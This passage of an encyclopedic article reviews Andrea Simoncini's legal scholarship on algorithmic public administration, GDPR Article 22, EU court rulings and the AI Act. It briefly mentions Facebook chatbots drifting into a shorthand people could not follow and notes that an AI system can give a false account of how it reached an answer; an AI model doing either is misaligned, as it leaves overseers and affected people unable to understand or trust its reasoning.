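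Welfare gets much less attention. Simoncini and Longo list it, along with employment services and tax, among the fields where governments use algorithms, but describe no welfare program or claimant. Their closest discussion is a summary of Mariavittoria Catanzariti's chapter on public administration in general. Catanzariti compares algorithms with bureaucracy as the sociologist Max Weber described it, because people must obey both and neither leaves room for unpredictable choices. However, a bureaucracy of the kind Weber described follows rules that people can read, and a decision produced from data may not follow such rules. The comparison is useful, but a real case would have shown whether claimants lose the ability to challenge decisions.

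The remedies are again hybrid constitutional law and protection "by education". Pollicino and De Gregorio's opening chapter in Micklitz and colleagues suggests a difficulty with building rights into technology. Platforms already use AI to decide which posts to remove, and so set a private standard of free speech for which nobody holds them to account. Engineers who build a right into a machine also have to interpret that right. Teaching them constitutional law may improve their interpretation, but it does not give anyone a court in which to dispute it.

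### The commentary on Article 22

With Sartor and Francesca Lagioia, Simoncini also wrote a commentary in Italian on Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions and profiling. The EUI's page on Simoncini lists it as a contribution to a book, with the article's heading as its title. Simoncini had criticised the article in 2019 for its wide exceptions. The commentary, which has a specialist in legal informatics among its authors, has to explain the article to lawyers who need to apply it, whatever its authors think of it.

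### Four funded projects

Simoncini has led three research projects and one teaching project in this field. The table uses the dates in the University of Florence profile.

| Project | Funder | Dates | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| SE.CO.RE.TECH. | Italian research ministry | From 2019 | Self-regulation and co-regulation of emerging technologies |
| COLTECH | European Commission, as co-funder | 2021–24 | A course on the constitutional law of technology |
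| CYBERIGHTS | SERICS Foundation | From 2022 | Law and regulation for a safer cyberspace |
| SafeAI4PA | Italian research ministry | From 2023 | Safe AI systems for public administrations |

SE.CO.RE.TECH. and SafeAI4PA are PRIN projects, funded by Italy's state scheme for research of significant national interest. SE.CO.RE.TECH. is the closest to Simoncini's earlier career as a scholar of the sources of law, because it deals with who makes the rules for technology. It covers self-regulation, in which companies write their own rules, and co-regulation, in which they share the task with public authorities. The project's subtitle, "Towards a technological rule of law", suggests that he did not want to leave rule-making to the companies. SE.CO.RE.TECH. is also the Italian project thanked for financial support in the Cambridge volume.

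COLTECH was a Jean Monnet module, a type of EU grant for university teaching. CYBERIGHTS belongs to the SERICS Foundation's strand on the human, social and legal sides of cybersecurity, which involves Italy's National Research Council. SafeAI4PA concerns the use of AI by public bodies, which is also the subject of the Lazio teachers' cases and much of Simoncini's later writing, including his work on the AI Act.

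### Department, courses and advisory posts

From 2019 to 2023, Simoncini directed Florence's Department of Legal Sciences and sat on the board of the Fondazione Cassa di Risparmio di Firenze. In 2022 he also joined the national executive committee of the conference of Italian law school directors.

His teaching changed along with his research. He now teaches Constitutional Law of Technology to law students, who can also write their final thesis in the subject, and a course on freedom, security and cyberspace in a master's degree on law for sustainability and security. In the engineering school's master's degree in AI, he teaches Rights and Rules for Artificial Intelligence, which Longo also teaches. This course comes closest to putting protection "by education" into practice, because its students may later build AI systems.

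Since 2022 Simoncini has been on the teaching board of a national doctoral programme in cybersecurity, based at the IMT School in Lucca. He is also on the scientific board of the national cybersecurity laboratory run by CINI, a computer science consortium of Italian universities. He is now also an adjunct professor at Notre Dame's law school.

He has also kept a connection with the EUI. Its digital society site lists him as a member of the scientific committee, and its centre for media pluralism includes him on its team page.

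## Algorithms in public administration and the AI Act, 2019 to 2026

On 13 December 2019, less than ten months after Simoncini published his article on the unconstitutional algorithm, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, adopted the same three principles in its judgment no. 8472. The Council hears appeals from the regional administrative courts, including the Lazio court that had ruled on the teachers' software. Judgment no. 8472 also concerned an algorithm that the Ministry of Education had used to transfer teachers.

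### The three principles in court and in legislation

In April 2019 the Council of State treated an algorithm as an ordinary administrative rule written in code (judgment no. 2270). Such a rule must be public and reasonable, and judges must be able to check it. The December judgment added principles from European law. *Algoritmico, troppo algoritmico* (Laviola 2020) notes that it also accepted algorithms in decisions where officials have discretion, provided that the algorithm is knowable and the competent body takes responsibility for the result. The court found that the ministry had not met these principles.

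The 2023 public contracts code then put these three principles into legislation. Its Article 30 requires public buyers to automate their work where possible, including with AI and blockchain, and Piantedosi (2025) finds that it limits automated decisions by the same principles.

| Principle | Simoncini's article (February 2019) | Judgment 8472 (December 2019) | Contracts code, Article 30 (2023) |
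|---|---|---|---|
| Knowability | A right to know that an algorithm is deciding and to understand its logic | The same right, extended to the algorithm's authors, design, priorities and data | A right for bidders to know of automated decisions and understand their logic |
| Non-exclusivity | The human must give reasons for agreeing, or at least explain the logic | A human must be able to check, validate or reject the result | The court's formula |
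| Non-discrimination | A rule drawn from Recital 71 of the GDPR, aimed mainly at biased data | A rule drawn from Recital 71 | A duty to prevent discriminatory effects on bidders |

The code clearly follows the court, since it repeats the phrase about checking, validating or rejecting. It is harder to show that the court followed Simoncini. Laviola, then a trainee at the Council of State, notes that Simoncini's article lists the three principles, but does not say that the judges took them from it. The judgment also cites the Loomis case in support of non-exclusivity, as Simoncini had done. But both could have started from the GDPR, and Carloni (2020) reports in *I principi della legalità algoritmica* that other Italian scholars had already stressed the importance of Article 22. In a 2020 chapter, *Amministrazione digitale algoritmica. Il quadro costituzionale* ("Algorithmic digital administration: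 the constitutional framework"), Simoncini himself writes only that scholars had "in some way" called for the non-discrimination rule, and cites his own article.

The article and the judgment differ most on what the human has to do. Carloni points out that the court lets the human merely check and validate the machine's result, and considers this looser than Article 22. Simoncini had warned that the algorithm's practical force turns this kind of check into a formality. An official who approved every result without giving reasons might satisfy the court's formula but would fail Simoncini's test.

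### Two rulings from Luxembourg

The EU Court of Justice addressed this problem in *SCHUFA*, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had turned down a woman with a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The company gave only a general outline and said that its clients made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

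The *SCHUFA* ruling largely addresses Simoncini's worry about non-exclusivity. He had argued that people can rarely prove that an official merely followed the machine. After *SCHUFA*, it may be enough to prove that those who use a score nearly always follow it, which statistics can show. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

However, the exceptions for contracts, consent and legislation remain, and the Court left the German judges to decide whether German law validly authorised the scoring. The Court's reasoning also relied on two companies being involved. The lender could not have explained a score that it had not calculated, so the customer would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The implications are less clear for a public body that runs its own software and has an official sign the results.

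*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned a customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that Article 15 of the GDPR, on access to personal data, entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

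The ruling is therefore closer to Simoncini's view on whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation than to that of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi. But it applies only to decisions under Article 22, so it may not cover advisory scores.

### Acts without a will

In a 2020 chapter, Simoncini argues that Italy needs a "constitutional rule of technology" because its courts designed their principles for a simpler kind of program. He distinguishes digital administration, in which officials make decisions and use computers to write, store or send them, from algorithmic administration, in which software determines the content of the decisions.

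Italian legal theory defines a legal act as an expression of human will. The Council of State could fit the teachers' software into this theory because people had written all the rules and the machine only applied them. A machine-learning system derives its own criteria, and so produces what Simoncini calls "acts without will". Some judges would prefer not to recognise these as acts, but he thinks that would help nobody, because the law would then treat them as mere facts, like an accident. The authority might owe damages, but the rules on how to make and challenge administrative acts would not automatically apply.

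Simoncini accepts that the Council of State knew about deep learning, but objects that the court applied principles to it that suit only fixed rules. In judgment no. 7891 of 2021, quoted by Benelli (2025) in *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza*, the court did distinguish traditional algorithms from machine learning. But that dispute was about the purchase of pacemakers, so the court did not have to decide what duties an authority has towards a person assessed by such a system.

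Simoncini's own rule combines non-exclusivity with a duty to give reasons that people can understand. This duty also covers non-discrimination, since nobody can detect a discriminatory reason without knowing the reasons. He suggests that the human is there precisely to supply the explanation, which links the two parts of the rule. He finds support in a 2018 ruling by the French Constitutional Council, which allowed fully automated administrative decisions provided that the authority controls the algorithm and can explain in detail to the person affected how it was applied to them.

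The chapter's boldest claim is that the Italian Constitution protects people better than the GDPR does, so that neither consent, a contract nor even a statute could make a purely algorithmic public decision lawful. The support is thin, resting mainly on the Lazio judgments of 2018, and Simoncini acknowledges that the Council of State has moved away from their restrictive approach. The Council also derived the non-exclusivity principle mainly from Article 22 of the GDPR, which contains the exceptions he wants the Constitution to override.

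Some of his most useful cases involve no machine learning. Public bodies that accept applications only online have excluded candidates because the website failed, and in May 2020 the Council of State said that they should keep a conventional procedure as a backup (judgment no. 3148). Simoncini also mentions Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for checking welfare payments, but describes only how it was meant to work. The scheme spread recipients' annual income evenly over the year and demanded that many of them repay debts they did not owe. In November 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. The arithmetic was easy to follow, so an explanation alone would not have prevented the harm. Somebody had to check the individual case, which is a good reason to keep non-exclusivity separate from knowability.

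*Il linguaggio dell'intelligenza artificiale e la tutela costituzionale dei diritti* (Simoncini, 2023) approaches the same problem through language. It began as a paper for the 2022 congress of Italian constitutional lawyers in Messina. It opens with a 2017 experiment in which Facebook researchers made two chatbots bargain over objects such as books, hats and balls. The chatbots were not required to keep to English and drifted into a shorthand that people could not follow. Simoncini dismisses the science-fiction reading of this story. The researchers stopped the experiment because they wanted a system that could deal with people, and he concludes that machines used by ordinary people must share their language. He then argues for a constitutional right to comprehensible and "reasonable" technology, based on Article 24 of the Constitution, which guarantees access to the courts and the right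 to a defence.

Chatbots were already writing fluent Italian when the article appeared in April 2023, but a system that shares a language with people can still give a false account of how it reached its answer. A right to comprehensible technology is worth having only if the explanation is also accurate. The words "actually applied" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* suggest a similar requirement.

### The AI Act as market law

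The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI, imposes detailed duties on high-risk ones, such as selecting job applicants or assessing benefit claims, and imposes few on most others. Simoncini (2025), in *AI Act e digital constitutionalism*, a short piece for the *BioLaw Journal*, argues with reservations that the Act belongs to digital constitutionalism. The Act rests on the EU's power to regulate the internal market. He describes it as industrial law on product safety, based on risk rather than rights and openly a compromise, but considers several of its rules constitutional in substance.

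Simoncini welcomes the AI Act's duty to let people know when they are dealing with a machine, which he calls "digital loyalty" and considers crucial against deepfakes. He also welcomes human oversight of high-risk systems (Article 14), though he considers it a weaker version of the GDPR's right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. He sees the duty to make these systems understandable to their users (Article 13) as a reduced version of the general right to an explanation. He does not mention Article 86, which comes closer to what he wants. It covers most kinds of high-risk system. People significantly affected by a decision have a right to a clear explanation of the part the system played in it, even if a human took the decision.

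Simoncini is most enthusiastic about Article 10, on the quality of training data, because it shifts attention from algorithms to the data they learn from. He reads it as allowing only representative, reliable and unbiased data. The text is less strict, requiring data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible". The chapter on Article 10 in *Commentario tematico del Regolamento (UE) 2024/1689 e della legge italiana*, edited by D'Amico, Balaguer Callejón and colleagues (2026), criticises this flexible standard and the reliance on companies to certify themselves.

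He also praises the requirement that public bodies and private providers of public services assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it, though he notes fears about the cost to smaller firms. He welcomes regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products together with regulators, because they make it easier to innovate while complying.

Simoncini's criticisms of the AI Act draw on his expertise in the sources of law. The Act fills 144 pages and overlaps with at least seven other EU measures on data, platforms and cybersecurity, and he expects hundreds of national and European institutions to help apply it. Although an EU regulation should apply directly, this one leaves many key choices to national legislation, later Commission acts and technical standards bodies. Simoncini uses the German jurist Carl Schmitt's term "dilatory compromise" for rules that politicians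 leave vague because they cannot agree. A technical body then has to settle the matter, and he warns that this leaves room for lobbying.

Simoncini quotes Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which counts about 13,000 EU acts from 2019 to 2024, against some 3,500 federal laws and 2,000 resolutions in the United States. Draghi admits that the comparison is imperfect, and the American figure leaves out state laws and federal agencies' regulations. Simoncini's conclusion does not depend on the comparison. He argues that if compliance costs too much, companies will evade the rules or go elsewhere, and people will lose the protection. He therefore wants simpler rules to protect rights, which he distinguishes from deregulation.

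### Is risk the wrong foundation?

Toscano argues in *Oltre il risk-based approach, verso un "costituzionalismo algoritmico sostanziale" nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025) that the risk-based approach itself fails to protect rights, so simplification would not satisfy him. In his view, a constitutional right is supposed to limit power, but a risk assessment turns it into one factor to weigh against others. His best example is manipulation. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm that the Act bans manipulative AI only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm", and Toscano infers that some manipulation is now lawful. He would replace the approach with a fundamental right to human interaction and a duty to build constitutional principles into systems from the start.

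The inference goes too far, because manipulation below the Act's threshold may still break consumer or data protection law. But Toscano identifies a weakness in Simoncini's position. Simoncini concedes that the Act protects rights less fully than the GDPR does on human intervention, and simplifying the Act would not change that. The two men have similar views on design, since Toscano's second proposal resembles Simoncini's hybrid constitutional law.

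The AI Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties by up to sixteen months as part of a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus. D'Amico and colleagues still describe the package as a proposal in their 2026 commentary. The high-risk duties include human oversight, data quality and impact assessments, so the postponement would delay the parts of the Act that Simoncini values most.

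Italy added its own statute, Law 132 of 23 September 2025, in force since 10 October 2025. It allows public bodies to use AI only in support of officials, who remain solely responsible for the decision. This rule extends something like non-exclusivity from public contracts to the whole administration, but it does not specify how closely the official must check the AI's output. The law also confirmed the government's cybersecurity and digital services agencies as the main AI authorities. Simoncini had objected to this plan because the AI Act requires independent authorities. The law gave the government twelve months to issue decrees adapting Italian law to the Act.

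### Artificial general intelligence

Simoncini also regrets that the Act does not ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems that can learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. He calls these systems "agentic" AI and believes their sole purpose is to replace people. He sees a growing global consensus for a ban or at least a moratorium on developing them.

But AGI and agentic AI are different. "General" refers to the range of tasks a system can do, while "agentic" means that it pursues a goal over many steps, often using other software. A program that only books travel can be agentic without being general, and a general system might only answer questions. A ban on agents would cover coding assistants already in everyday use, while a ban on AGI would need a test for when a system has become general enough. The Act does regulate general-purpose models, with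 stricter duties for those that pose a systemic risk.

Simoncini gives no source for the consensus, and public positions since then do not support it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be developed safely. Many well-known AI scientists signed it, but it concerns systems that far surpass humans, a higher threshold than his.

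A moratorium, the milder option, is also disputed. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause, though his company has a commercial interest in avoiding one.

### Three kinds of technology

In 2026 Simoncini returned to cybernetic power in *Potere cibernetico e futuro del diritto costituzionale* ("Cybernetic power and the future of constitutional law"), published in the journal *Quaderni costituzionali*. According to the abstract, this power interferes with freedom through three kinds of technology: decision-making, persuasive and cognitive. His 2019 article had distinguished only two routes, direct and indirect. The remedies in the abstract are still constitutional precaution and hybrid constitutional law.
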